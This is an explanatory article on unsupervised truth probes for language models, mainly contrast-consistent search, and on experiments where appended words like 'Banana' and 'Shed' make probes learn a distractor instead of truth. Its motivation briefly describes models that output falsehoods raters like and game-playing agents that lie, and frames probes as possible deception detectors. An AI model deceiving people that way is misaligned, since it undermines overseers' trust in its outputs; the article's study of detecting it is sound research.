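# When Unsupervised Truth Probes Learn a Prominent Feature Instead of Truth

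## How a truth probe is trained without labels

An unsupervised truth probe is a small classifier, trained without the right answers, that estimates from a language model's internal activations whether a piece of text is true. The best-known training method is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They found that it answered yes-no questions somewhat better than the language models' own outputs did. From 2023 on, other researchers found that when the texts carry a second conspicuous feature, even a random word added to the end, CCS often yields a classifier for that feature instead of truth.

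### Why anyone wants such a probe

The case for unsupervised truth probes begins with how people train language models. A model that learns to imitate human writing can pick up human misconceptions, and a model that learns from human ratings can end up producing false text that the raters like or can't check. Burns and colleagues made this argument in 2022. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues repeat it in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), and expect the problem to get worse as models move into domains where human feedback is less reliable. But a model that produces false text may still have information about what is true. Burns and colleagues give the example of agents that learn to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players gain by lying. Such an agent's messages would be poor evidence of what is true, but its activations might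 still distinguish its lies from its other messages.

A supervised truth probe is trained on statements that people have marked as true or false. It works well on ordinary questions, but it could learn what people believe instead of what is true, and people can't supply labels for questions beyond human ability. According to Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, the advantage of training without labels is that the method doesn't assume the truth values inside the model match the human ones.

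*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure how much language models know beyond what they express in their outputs. It defines a model's knowledge of a question as the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct one scores higher. It compared scores based only on the model's output probabilities with scores from a linear classifier on its internal states. Across about 1,700 factual questions, the classifier ranked answers better for all three open-weight models tested, by an average of 40% in relative terms. The gap ranged from 14% for Meta's Llama to 57% for Google's Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the classifier scored the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

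Their classifier learned from labels, so this is evidence that the information exists and that a linear classifier can find it, but not that a method without labels will. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023) comes closer to that. It describes models trained to give wrong answers in certain contexts. Probes on their middle layers, including unsupervised ones, generalized well from the truthful contexts to the untruthful ones.

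*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) uses "knowledge" as shorthand for whatever information in a model's weights lets it make consistently successful predictions. The word has little philosophical meaning in this literature.

### From one question to two lists of numbers

The researcher writes out a question with each of its two possible answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". These two texts form a contrast pair. One is true and the other false, and the researcher doesn't need to know which. Contrast pairs can be built for any task with two mutually exclusive answers. For film reviews, the appended answers, or label words, are "positive" and "negative".

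The language model then splits each text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each layer, computes a list of numbers for every token, called its activations. In GPT-J, an open model from 2021 that Burns and colleagues tested, each list has 4,096 numbers. The probe gets only one list per text, from the last token at a chosen layer. The label word comes at the end of the text, so by that token the model has processed both the question and the proposed answer.

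A linear probe is about as simple as a classifier gets. It multiplies each number in the list by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function σ:

p(x) = σ(θ · x + b)

Here x is the activation, θ the list of weights and b the constant. The weights θ define a direction in the space of activations, and p(x) depends on how far x lies along that direction. Training a probe mostly means choosing the direction.

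The two texts in a pair differ in truth, but they also differ in their last word, and Canavan and colleagues expect most of the raw difference in the activations to come from the word. A probe that sorted texts by whether they end in "Yes" would be useless. Burns and colleagues therefore normalize the activations by subtracting the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from that of each "Yes" text, and the average of all the "No" texts from that of each "No" text.

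A made-up example with a single number per text shows the effect. Suppose that the ending "Yes" contributes +10 and "No" contributes −10, while being true contributes +1 and being false −1. If half the questions have the answer yes, the "Yes" texts average 10 and the "No" texts average −10. "Are cats mammals? Yes" starts at 11 and ends up at +1. "Are cats mammals? No" starts at −11 and ends up at −1. For "Are snakes mammals?" it comes out the other way round, with −1 for "Yes" and +1 for "No". The word has left no trace and only truth remains. (Real activations need not add up this neatly.)

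The method assumes that yes and no are correct about equally often. If the answer is yes to nine questions in ten, the two averages move to 10.8 and −10.8. The cat pair then ends up at +0.2 and −0.2, and the snake pair at −1.8 and +1.8. Most pairs are now close to zero, where a probe can hardly separate the two answers. Burns and colleagues balanced the correct answers in their datasets, which takes labels. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that CCS may therefore not be truly unsupervised, and its experiments show that imbalance can stop the method from working. Balanced data is hard to get in practice because, to take an example from Canavan and colleagues, someone looking for malicious code will mostly have harmless code to train on.

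Burns and colleagues also rescale each half by a single number based on the average length of its activations, though they say this matters less than subtracting the mean. Farquhar and colleagues instead divide each coordinate by its standard deviation.

### The CCS loss

Write p⁺ for the probe's output on the "Yes" text and p⁻ for its output on the "No" text. If these are probabilities of being true they should add up to one, since exactly one of the texts is true. Burns and colleagues turn that into a penalty, the consistency term:

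[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

A probe could bring this to zero by outputting 0.5 for everything. To rule that out they add a confidence term, which is small only if at least one of the two outputs is close to zero:

min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The CCS loss is the sum of the two terms, averaged over all contrast pairs. If the probe outputs 0.9 for "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.2 for "Are cats mammals? No", the consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. If it outputs 0.5 for both, the consistency term is zero, but the confidence term is 0.5² = 0.25, so the loss is 0.25. The confidence term alone isn't enough either, because it is zero when a probe outputs 0 for both texts. The consistency term is 1 in that case.

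Training starts from a random θ and adjusts θ and b step by step to lower the loss. Burns and colleagues do this ten times and keep the run with the lowest loss, a choice that needs no labels. Farquhar and colleagues report all 50 of their runs because they want to see how much the outcome depends on the starting point.

The confidence term has a quirk. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, worked out that a probe which outputs the same number for every text gets its lowest loss, 0.2, when that number is 0.4. Nothing about truth favours 0.4 over 0.6. Farquhar and colleagues trace the bias to the confidence term, which checks for outputs near 0 and ignores outputs near 1, and they replace it with a symmetric version:

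min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)²

| Outputs (p⁺, p⁻) | Consistency | Original confidence | Original loss | Symmetric loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.2) | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| (0.1, 0.8) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| (0.6, 0.6) | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Replacing each output with one minus itself turns (0.9, 0.2) into (0.1, 0.8). The two pairs are equally confident and equally consistent, but the original loss is less than half as large for the second. The symmetric loss is the same for both.

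Schouten and Bloem, who use the symmetric form, tested whether the confidence term does more than rule out the all-0.5 solution, which is why Burns and colleagues introduced it. They trained probes on Llama-2-7b with one of the two terms missing. When they dropped the confidence term, they ruled out the all-0.5 solution by fixing the length of θ so that it couldn't shrink to zero and removing the directions in which the training data don't vary. These probes still averaged only 58% accuracy on IMDB, a set of film reviews, and 67% on statements about cities, against 87% and 99% for the full loss. Probes trained with only the confidence term did far better, at 81% and 98%.

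Their explanation is that a probe needs large scores to push its outputs away from 0.5, and for a θ of given length the scores are largest along the directions in which the activations vary most. So the confidence term pulls the probe towards high-variance directions, whatever those directions encode. In their tests on film reviews, probes trained with only the confidence term had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the direction of greatest variance (1 would mean the same direction, 0 an unrelated one). This is a good reason to suspect, even before any experiment with distracting words, that CCS will tend to learn whatever feature is prominent.

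### One prediction, and which side means "true"

After training, p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ are both estimates of the probability that the answer is yes. They seldom agree exactly, so Burns and colleagues average them, ½[p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)]. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the average is 0.85, which is above 0.5, so the prediction is yes.

Averaging the two outputs hides a fair amount of inconsistency between them. Roger measured the loss on questions that the probes had not trained on and found it sometimes above 0.2, which is worse than always outputting 0.4. The probes often rated "Yes" and "No" as both true, or both as false, so their accuracy did not come from outputs that behaved like probabilities. Accuracy stayed high because the output further from 0.5 tended to be the right one and decided the average.

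Outputs of (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have a loss of zero, so a probe that gets every question right has the same loss as one that gets every question wrong. After training, researchers still have to decide which side means "true". Burns and colleagues compute the test accuracy under both readings and report the higher one. Farquhar and colleagues do the same and call it truth-disambiguation. Canavan and colleagues pick the reading with the higher AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true item scores above a randomly chosen false one.

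All of these rules need the answer key. They use only a single bit of information from it per probe, but this means the accuracies in these papers are not strictly label-free and can't fall below 50%. Canavan and colleagues also use the layer at which CCS did best on the unmodified version of their mathematics dataset, and finding that layer presumably required the answer key as well.

Burns and colleagues sketch a way to work out which side of the probe is the true side without labels. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one is true and the other is false. Joining them with "and" therefore gives a false statement, and the side where the probe puts it is the false side. This works only if the model can evaluate conjunctions. They present the method as possible in principle, but use labels to choose the side in their own evaluations.

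### PCA, k-means, a floor and a ceiling

The loss may not be needed. Burns and colleagues also subtracted the normalized "No" activation from the normalized "Yes" activation for each question, then used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction in which these differences vary most. The classifier projects each question's difference onto that direction and splits the questions at zero. In the made-up example, the difference is +2 for cats and −2 for snakes. The hope is that truth will account for most of the variation, since the two halves of a pair are almost identical apart from their truth.

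PCA does not explicitly require probabilities that add up to one, but its objective is similar to that of CCS. Let u and v be the scores of the two halves along some direction. After normalization both average zero, so the variance of u − v is the average of u² plus the average of v² minus twice the average of uv. The squares are large when the scores are extreme, which is roughly what the confidence term rewards. The uv term increases the variance when u and v have opposite signs, as the consistency term requires.

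Farquhar and colleagues add k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, which sorts the difference vectors into two groups by their distance from each group's centre. Burns and colleagues had their own clustering method, bimodal salience search, because they saw a weakness in PCA. A network can stretch one direction of its activations and undo the stretch in a later layer without changing its behaviour, so the variance along a direction depends partly on arbitrary scaling. Bimodal salience search looks for a direction in which the differences form two tight clumps. It divides the spread within the clumps by the total spread, so stretching a direction doesn't change the result.

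To tell whether any of these probes has learned something, researchers compare it with an untrained probe that has random weights. Roger found that random probes average 75% accuracy on some easy datasets, partly because the sign of a probe can be chosen freely. He concluded that comparing a probe with 50% guessing overrates it. A CCS co-author correctly replied in the comments that a rise from 75% to 95% still cuts the errors to a fifth.

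The ceiling is logistic regression, a supervised linear probe trained on both halves of each pair and the correct answers. Burns and colleagues test it on questions it was not trained on. Farquhar and colleagues report its accuracy on the training questions, which inflates the ceiling, so their results probably overstate the gap between it and the unsupervised methods.

### What Burns and colleagues found in 2022

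"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested six language models, all small by present standards, on ten datasets that ranged from film reviews to common-sense reasoning. The baseline was calibrated zero-shot prompting, which uses the model's own choice between the two label words, with the threshold shifted so that half of the predictions go each way. It also relies on the answers being balanced. The averages below leave out one model, T0, because it had already been trained on nine of the ten datasets.

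| Method | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 62.8% |
| Calibrated zero-shot | 67.2% |
| PCA on pair differences | 70.1% |
| Bimodal salience search | 70.2% |
| CCS | 71.2% |
| Logistic regression, with labels | 83.7% |

CCS accuracy also varied less with the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points compared with 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot. Probes also transferred between tasks. Training on Amazon product reviews alone gave an average accuracy of 71.8% across the datasets, so CCS was not just learning features specific to each dataset.

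The result that did most to promote the idea of hidden knowledge came from a misleading prompt. Burns and colleagues put a string of absurd answers before each question, including one that said the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. This had little effect on most of the models, but the calibrated zero-shot accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model seemed to output falsehoods while its activations still represented the truth. But a footnote in the paper reports that a prefix with correct answers had much the same effect, so the drop may have come from the strangeness of the prompt rather than from imitation of wrong answers.

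Burns and colleagues attribute the success of CCS to the special structure of truth, which has "consistency properties that few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy". Their own table fits this explanation poorly, since PCA, which has no consistency term, comes within about a point of CCS. Farquhar and colleagues take the small gap as a sign that much of CCS's performance comes from the contrast pairs and very little from the loss. They also prove that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the loss perfectly, whereas Burns expected a model to have few enough truth-like features to sort through.

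## The appended words "Banana" and "Shed"

The proof shows that irrelevant properties can satisfy the CCS loss, but not that training ever finds one. Perhaps no linear probe can express such a property, or perhaps truth is always easier to find. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research tested this in the same paper, published in December 2023. They added an irrelevant property to a set of film reviews and checked whether the probes learned it.

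In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues write that they first spent a lot of time trying to turn CCS into a deception detector, which would compare a model's claims with the knowledge CCS found in its activations.

### Two versions of the prompt

The experiment uses the IMDb reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter Google DeepMind language model from 2022. Chinchilla has more than six times as many parameters as T5-11B, one of the models that Burns and colleagues tested.

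The default prompt follows a template from Burns and colleagues. It presents a review as an example and ends with "Between positive and negative, the sentiment of this example is", followed by the label word "positive" or "negative".

For the modified prompt, Farquhar and colleagues split the questions at random into two groups of equal size. They added a full stop and the word "Banana" to every text in one group, and a full stop and the word "Shed" to every text in the other. Both halves of a pair get the same word. Four made-up reviews show the pattern:

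| Review | Correct answer | Ending of the "positive" half | Ending of the "negative" half |
|---|---|---|---|
| I laughed all the way through. | positive | positive. Banana | negative. Banana |
| A warm and clever film. | positive | positive. Shed | negative. Shed |
| Two hours I won't get back. | negative | positive. Shed | negative. Shed |
| The plot makes no sense. | negative | positive. Banana | negative. Banana |

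The appended word is a distractor, a feature of the text that is unrelated to the right answer but that a probe could learn instead of truth. Because the words are assigned at random, "Banana" is no more common after positive reviews than after negative ones. If a probe had learned truth, its output would not depend on which word was appended.

Only the prompt differs between the two conditions. Both use activations from layer 30 of 80 and the same training procedure. PCA and k-means do well at this layer on the default prompts, so a bad choice of layer can't explain a failure on the modified ones.

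The extra word also changes the token from which the probe takes its activation. This is the last token of the text, which belongs to the label word in the default prompt and to "Banana" or "Shed" in the modified one. Information about the review and the label word can still reach that token, but its activation probably also carries a strong trace of the appended word. Because the experiment puts the distractor exactly where the probe takes its activation, it is a good way to test whether a probe can learn a distractor instead of truth, but it gives a poor estimate of how often that would happen.

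The comparison also lacks a condition in which every text ends in the same extra word. That would have separated the effect of having two different words from the effect of taking the activation one word later. Farquhar and colleagues largely compensate with a second way of scoring the probes.

### Two answer keys for the same predictions

Each probe makes one prediction per question, which Farquhar and colleagues score in two ways. Ground-truth accuracy is the share of questions on which the prediction matches the sentiment of the review. Distractor accuracy, which they call Banana/Shed accuracy, is the share on which it matches the appended word.

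Take a probe that has learned only the word and puts "Banana" reviews on the positive side. In the table above it gets the first and third reviews right and the second and fourth wrong. That is 50% on sentiment and 100% on the word. With balanced reviews and randomly assigned words, the expected scores are:

| What the probe has learned | Ground-truth accuracy | Distractor accuracy |
|---|---|---|
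| The sentiment of the review | 100% | 50% |
| The appended word | 50% | 100% |
| Nothing | 50% | 50% |

The last two rows would look the same if ground-truth accuracy were the only score. A researcher who saw 50% might conclude that the method had failed, perhaps because the strange ending had confused the model. The second score can show that the probe is instead classifying accurately by the distractor, an outcome this report calls capture.

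A score of 50% on both keys is harder to interpret than it appears in the table, because a probe can learn a definite rule and still get that score. For example, it could put positive reviews followed by "Banana" and negative reviews followed by "Shed" on one side, and all other reviews on the opposite side.

Each of the 50 runs per method had its own random seed. For CCS, the seed only sets the starting weights, so any difference between runs comes from those weights. Farquhar and colleagues balanced the correct answers and dropped every pair with a text longer than 512 tokens.

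### What the probes learned

On the default prompts, CCS, PCA and k-means all had high ground-truth accuracy, consistent with Burns and colleagues' findings. On the modified prompts, where the appended words had no connection to the reviews, ground-truth accuracy fell to chance (50%) for all three methods.

PCA and k-means scored highly on the appended word. CCS was less uniform. Its distractor accuracy was bimodal, which means that the runs piled up around two separate values instead of spreading around one. A substantial number of them classified the word with 100% accuracy. The rest did not, but since ground-truth accuracy was at chance, they hadn't found the sentiment of the reviews instead. (The paper shows the full distributions as plots, and the 50% and the 100% are the only exact scores in its text for this experiment.)

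Anyone who follows Burns and colleagues and keeps only the run with the lowest loss will not see this split between runs. In principle, this rule also doesn't prevent the probe from learning the appended word instead of truth, because a classifier for that word can reach a loss of zero too.

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that unsupervised methods track whatever feature is most prominent in the activations. This is nearly true by definition for PCA, which picks the direction of greatest variance. CCS is not defined in terms of variance, so the runs in which it learned the word are more informative. In those runs, a method designed around the logic of true and false statements produced a classifier for a random word, though many other runs on the same data did not.

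### Whether the sentiment was still there

The drop to 50% may have occurred because the appended word removed the information about sentiment at the last token. In that case no probe could have recovered it, and the experiment would reveal little about unsupervised training in particular.

A plot by Farquhar and colleagues is one piece of evidence against this. It shows each question as a point, with the activations projected onto their top three principal components. Colour marks the review's sentiment, and light or dark shading marks the appended word. With the modified prompts, the points fall mainly into a "Banana" group and a "Shed" group, and they separate less prominently by sentiment. Both features are therefore present, but the word is the stronger of the two.

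The picture also shows why the PCA probe fails. The probe uses only the top component, so if that component separates "Banana" from "Shed", the probe will miss sentiment however clearly another component separates it. But this is visual evidence about three directions out of thousands, and it doesn't show how accurately sentiment could be read from the activations.

The supervised ceiling, logistic regression, tests whether the information about truth is still present in the modified prompts. If it fails, the information is probably gone, at least in any form that a linear probe can use. If it succeeds, the information is there and the unsupervised methods failed to find it.

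Farquhar and colleagues write that their supervised baseline worked well in all their experiments, but they give no figure for this one in the text. They tested the baseline on the same questions they trained it on, so some of its success may come from memorized answers.

*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) closes most of this gap by repeating the experiment on Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. It appended random words to IMDb reviews in the same way, trained on 70% of the data and tested on the other 30%. Logistic regression reached 94% accuracy, while CCS averaged 53% and PCA 51%. Logistic regression can't have scored this well by memorizing answers, because the test reviews weren't in its training data. So, at least in Mistral-7B, sentiment was easy to read from the activations, but the unsupervised methods missed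 it almost completely.

### How much a word like "Banana" proves

A researcher who wanted to know what a model holds true would not add "Banana" to half of the questions. Farquhar and colleagues concede in the paper that a real dataset is unlikely to contain such a drastic feature, and in their forum post they call the intervention "pretty heavy-handed". Anyone who noticed the word could delete it.

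They answer that researchers don't always know which distractors their data contains. In the post, Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which every question happens to begin with either "What" or "Why". They worry more that researchers may be confused about what they want to measure, and that their own wording may introduce a feature they have no reason to look for.

This worry is reasonable, but the experiment only partly supports it. The experiment shows that a method can miss truth when a clean, strong, evenly split feature is also present. A question's opening word is also clean, but it is far from the last token and may have left only a faint trace by the end of the text. Whether methods also learn weaker, more natural features instead of truth would have to be tested separately.

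### Why a detector for the word should have failed

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks pointed out something strange about this result in a comment under Farquhar and colleagues' post. Both halves of a contrast pair end in the same word, so a probe that simply detected "Banana" would give them the same output, which the consistency term is designed to penalize.

A probe that outputs 1 for every text ending in "Banana" and 0 for every text ending in "Shed" has a loss of 1 on every pair. The consistency term is [1 − (1 − 1)]² = 1 for a "Banana" pair and [0 − (1 − 0)]² = 1 for a "Shed" pair. The symmetric confidence term is zero for both, because all the outputs are 0 or 1. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything has a loss of only 0.25, so training should move away from the "Banana"/"Shed" probe.

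The probe would also fail to tell the two words apart. Its averaged prediction would be ½[1 + (1 − 1)] = 0.5 for a "Banana" question and ½[0 + (1 − 0)] = 0.5 for a "Shed" question. Its distractor accuracy would therefore be 50%, whereas Farquhar and colleagues found 100% in many runs.

PCA and k-means appear to face a similar obstacle, since they use only the difference between the two halves of each pair. If "Banana" adds 5 to the same coordinate of both activations, subtracting one activation from the other removes the 5. Marks found this case less puzzling, because the differences could still contain a trace of the word if the model doesn't encode it as a simple addition.

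The requirement is stricter for CCS. To predict the appended word with 100% accuracy and a low loss, a probe must give the two halves of each pair opposite outputs, and the appended word must determine which half gets the high output. But the halves' text differs only in the label word, and normalization is meant to remove the label word's effect on the activations before training starts.

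## Why normalization does not remove the appended word

A probe can meet both requirements by responding to the combination of a text's last two words. For example, it can output 1 for texts that end in "positive. Banana" or "negative. Shed", and 0 for texts that end in "negative. Banana" or "positive. Shed".

| Appended word | Output on the "positive" half | Output on the "negative" half | Averaged prediction |
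|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 1 | 0 | ½[1 + (1 − 0)] = 1 |
| Shed | 0 | 1 | ½[0 + (1 − 1)] = 0 |

In every pair, one output is 0 and the other is 1, so both terms of the CCS loss are zero. The averaged prediction is 1 for every "Banana" question and 0 for every "Shed" question, which gives a distractor accuracy of 100%. Only this average over the pair detects the appended word, because a single text can get an output of 1 with either word.

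The combination this probe reads is an XOR ("exclusive or") feature, which is on when exactly one of two other features is on. Here those two features are "the label word is 'negative'" and "the appended word is 'Banana'".

Normalization leaves the XOR feature intact. Half of the "positive" texts end in "Banana" and have the XOR feature on, and the other half end in "Shed" and have it off, so its average is 0.5. The average is also 0.5 among the "negative" texts. Subtracting it turns the values 1 and 0 into +0.5 and −0.5, which a probe can separate just as easily. Normalization removes only what all texts with the same label word share, and the XOR feature varies among those texts.

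### Truth is an XOR feature too

This may look like a flaw that a stronger normalization could fix. But truth survives normalization in exactly the same way. The statement that the sentiment of a review is positive is true after a positive review and false after a negative one, so its truth depends on whether the label word and the review go together. Rohin Shah, one of the paper's authors, made this point in the discussion under the forum post. On film reviews CCS is supposed to learn the XOR of the sentiment and the label word, so a normalization that removed every combination with the label word would remove truth as well. (Someone who knew about "Banana" could subtract a separate average for each pairing of label word and appended word, which is the idea behind some later repairs.)

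The first theorem of Farquhar and colleagues states the symmetry in general terms. Let h be any property that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest. A probe that outputs h on the "Yes" half of each pair and 1 − h on the "No" half has a CCS loss of zero, and its averaged prediction is h.

The proof only requires putting these outputs into the formulas:

- Consistency: [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0.
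- Confidence: min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0.
- Averaged prediction: ½[h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h.

If h is "the answer is yes", this probe is the truth probe that Burns and colleagues wanted. If h is "the question ends in 'Banana'", it is the probe in the table above. The loss does not depend on what h means. A set of 20 questions has 2²⁰ such properties, more than a million, and each has a probe with a perfect score.

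The second theorem extends this to imperfect probes: for any probe and any way of classifying the questions, there is another probe with the same symmetric loss that classifies them that way. As Farquhar and colleagues note, neither theorem shows that a linear probe can express such a classifier or that training will find it. Most of the million properties are arbitrary lists of questions, and there's no reason for a language model's activations to contain a direction for them. So explaining the "Banana" result also requires a direction in the activations that encodes whether the label word and the appended word go together.

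### A worked example

The following model is made up for illustration, and its strengths are not measurements. It describes each text with three numbers that are either +1 or −1:

- t is the label word, +1 for "positive" and −1 for "negative".
- b is the appended word, +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". (It is not the constant b in the probe's formula, which is zero throughout this example.)
- s is the sentiment of the review, +1 for positive and −1 for negative.

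As in the experiment, b and s are balanced and independent of each other.

With this coding, XOR features become products. The product tb is +1 for "positive. Banana" and "negative. Shed", and −1 for the other two endings. The product ts is +1 when the label word fits the review, that is, when the text is true. Suppose the activation has five perpendicular directions. Three of them hold t, b and s. The fourth, called P, holds 3tb, and the fifth, called Q, holds ts. As a list of coordinates the activation is

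(t, b, s, 3tb, ts)

For the "positive" half, t is 1, so the activation is (1, b, s, 3b, s). Over the whole dataset b and s average out to zero, so the mean of this half is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, b, s, 3b, s). The "negative" half starts as (−1, b, s, −3b, −s) and ends up as (0, b, s, −3b, −s). The label word is gone from both, as intended. Subtracting the second list from the first gives the difference within the pair:

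(0, 0, 0, 6b, 2s)

The plain directions for the appended word and the sentiment cancel, as Marks pointed out. This leaves 6b along P and 2s along Q.

| Appended word | Review | Difference along P | Difference along Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | positive | 6 | 2 |
| Banana | negative | 6 | −2 |
| Shed | positive | −6 | 2 |
| Shed | negative | −6 | −2 |

The variance is 6² = 36 along P and 2² = 4 along Q, so PCA picks P, splits the questions at zero and recovers the appended word perfectly. Since b is independent of s, this split has a ground-truth accuracy of 50%. K-means also groups the questions by the appended word, because each question then lies at a squared distance of 4 from the centre of its group, compared with 36 when they are grouped by sentiment.

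If the two strengths are swapped, the activation holds tb along P and 3ts along Q, and the difference is 2b along P and 6s along Q. PCA then returns the sentiment, and a researcher would conclude that the method had found truth. If the activation held neither product, every difference would be zero and the method would find nothing. So unsupervised probes on contrast pairs depend on a feature multiplied by t whether they succeed or fail.

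Rescaling doesn't help much. Burns and colleagues divide each half by a single number, which leaves the ratio of 36 to 4 unchanged. Farquhar and colleagues divide each coordinate by its own standard deviation, which would make the two directions equal if P and Q each lay along a single coordinate. In a real network, a direction normally spreads over many coordinates, so this would not make them equal.

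### CCS on the same example

If the weights θ of a CCS probe have length 1 and point along P, the probe's score is 3b on the "positive" half and −3b on the "negative" half. The sigmoid turns opposite scores into outputs that sum to one, so the consistency term is zero. The smaller output is σ(−3) ≈ 0.047, and the confidence term is its square, so the loss is about 0.002. If θ points along Q instead, the scores are s and −s, the smaller output is σ(−1) ≈ 0.27, and the loss is about 0.07. Longer weights bring both losses closer to zero.

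| Length of θ | Loss along P (appended word) | Loss along Q (sentiment) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.07 |
| 3 | below 0.000001 | 0.002 |
| 5 | below 0.000001 | 0.00005 |

The lowest possible loss is therefore the same for both directions. But for any given length of θ, the loss is lower along the stronger direction, which agrees with what Schouten and Bloem say about the confidence term.

The random starting weights can also affect which feature the probe learns. When θ puts equal weight on P and Q, the scores on the four kinds of "positive" half are 4, 2, −2 and −4, in the order of the table of differences, and their signs follow the appended word. The signs follow the sentiment only when the weight on Q is more than three times the weight on P, which happens about one time in five if the starting direction is random within the plane of P and Q. Gradient descent then makes the dominant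 weight larger and the other one smaller, so each run ends up following the feature that its signs followed at the start.

That gives a simple reason why runs on identical data can end in different places, but it doesn't fully match the runs on Chinchilla. In the example, every run that misses the appended word finds the sentiment, whereas the CCS runs on Chinchilla that missed "Banana" and "Shed" didn't classify by sentiment either. Real activations have thousands of directions, and something else in them must have determined where those runs ended.

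### The exchange between Marks and Shah

Marks first guessed a different XOR, between "ends in 'Banana'" and "is a true statement". A probe for this XOR would have a low loss but score 50% on both answer keys, and the published plots rule that out.

Those defending the paper replied that the probe combines "Banana" with the label word, not with the truth of the statement. Shah added that although normalization removes the direction for the label word, language models also encode the XOR of the label word and the appended word along a separate direction. He suggested that this could be useful to a model because, with separate directions for two features and their XOR, later layers can compute any yes-or-no function of the two features with a weighted sum. He had seen such directions in PCA plots, but the plots were not in the paper, and he could not remember whether they came from the "Banana"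 experiment or from one with another distractor.

Marks thought this would be shocking as a general claim about language models, and he had a good argument. Suppose the activations hold two features, a and b, again coded as +1 and −1, and their product ab, all equally strongly. A supervised probe is trained to detect a on data in which b is always +1. On these data ab equals a, so the probe gives both the same weight. Its score is a + ab, which is 2a in training. On test data in which b is −1, the score is a − a = 0, and the probe does no better than chance. If models held XORs of all their features, probes should fail whenever any feature of the data changed between training and testing, and usually they don't.

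Shah answered that plain features are probably more prominent than their XORs. Suppose the activations hold 2a and ab. The probe then gives them weights in the ratio 2 to 1, and its score is 4a + ab. The score is 5a in training, where b is 1, and 3a when b flips to −1, so the probe still gets every case right, with a smaller margin. But if normalization has removed the direction for a, the probe must rely on ab and gets every case wrong when b flips. The normalization step in CCS likewise removes the direction for the label word. Shah expected that without this step, nearly all of the paper's experiments would show CCS learning only the label word.

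He also didn't think that models represent the XOR of every pair of features, and he called the wider pattern speculation. A statement followed by "Yes" or "No" might be a special case, since whether "No" is correct depends on whether the statement is true.

### Marks's experiments of January 2024

Marks reported in January 2024 that Shah was right, though he had set out to show the opposite. He used LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, with 1,500 short statements about cities, such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", and 1,500 negated ones, such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela". He put "Alice:" before half of the statements and "Bob:" before the rest. Each text had three features: the name, whether it contained "not", and whether it was true.

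He then trained supervised linear probes on 80% of the texts, using the activations of the final full stop at layer 14, and tested them on the remaining 20%. Probes for the XOR features had perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. He was most interested in the XOR of "Alice" and "not", because he could think of no reason for a model to represent whether exactly one of the two was present.

In another test, Marks copied the normalization step of CCS by subtracting the average activation of the negated statements from the activation of each one, and doing the same for the statements without negation. After this, no linear probe could detect "not", but probes could still detect the XOR of "not" with "Alice" and the XOR of "not" with truth. The "Banana" result requires XORs to remain detectable after normalization in this way.

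He also tried variants. In one, very close to the original experiment, each text was random writing by the model followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed". In every case he checked, he found a probe that read the XOR almost perfectly. The activations in this model have 5,120 numbers, more than the 2,400 city statements in the training set, so a linear probe could fit the training data whatever the activations contained. The relevant evidence is therefore the accuracy on the other statements.

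The plain features were more prominent than the XOR, as Shah had predicted. In a PCA of the activations, "not" lay along the first component and the name along the third, while their XOR was visible only from the sixth component on. But taking the difference within each pair cancels the plain features, so a weak XOR direction can still dominate the differences that CCS and PCA use.

A truth probe that Marks trained only on "Alice" statements also worked on "Bob" statements, but probes transferred less well from plain statements to negated ones.

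These experiments make the XOR account credible, but they don't show that the CCS runs on Chinchilla learned an XOR direction. They used labels to find such a direction in a different model, at a layer Marks chose because he had used it before.

### A control, a correction and a weaker replication

A linear probe can get 75% accuracy on the XOR of two balanced features without any XOR direction, by detecting whether at least one of them is on. This gives the right answer when neither feature is on or only one is, and the wrong answer when both are. An accuracy therefore has to be clearly above 75% to be evidence of an XOR direction.

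Marks tested whether any large network, trained or not, combines its inputs in so many ways that some direction matches the XOR of "Alice" and "not" by chance. He shuffled the weights within each of the model's parameter tensors, which preserves many of their statistics but destroys what the model has learned. Probes on the shuffled network could still detect "Alice" and "not", because each word still had its own embedding. They couldn't detect truth, and they did no better than the 75% baseline on the XOR.

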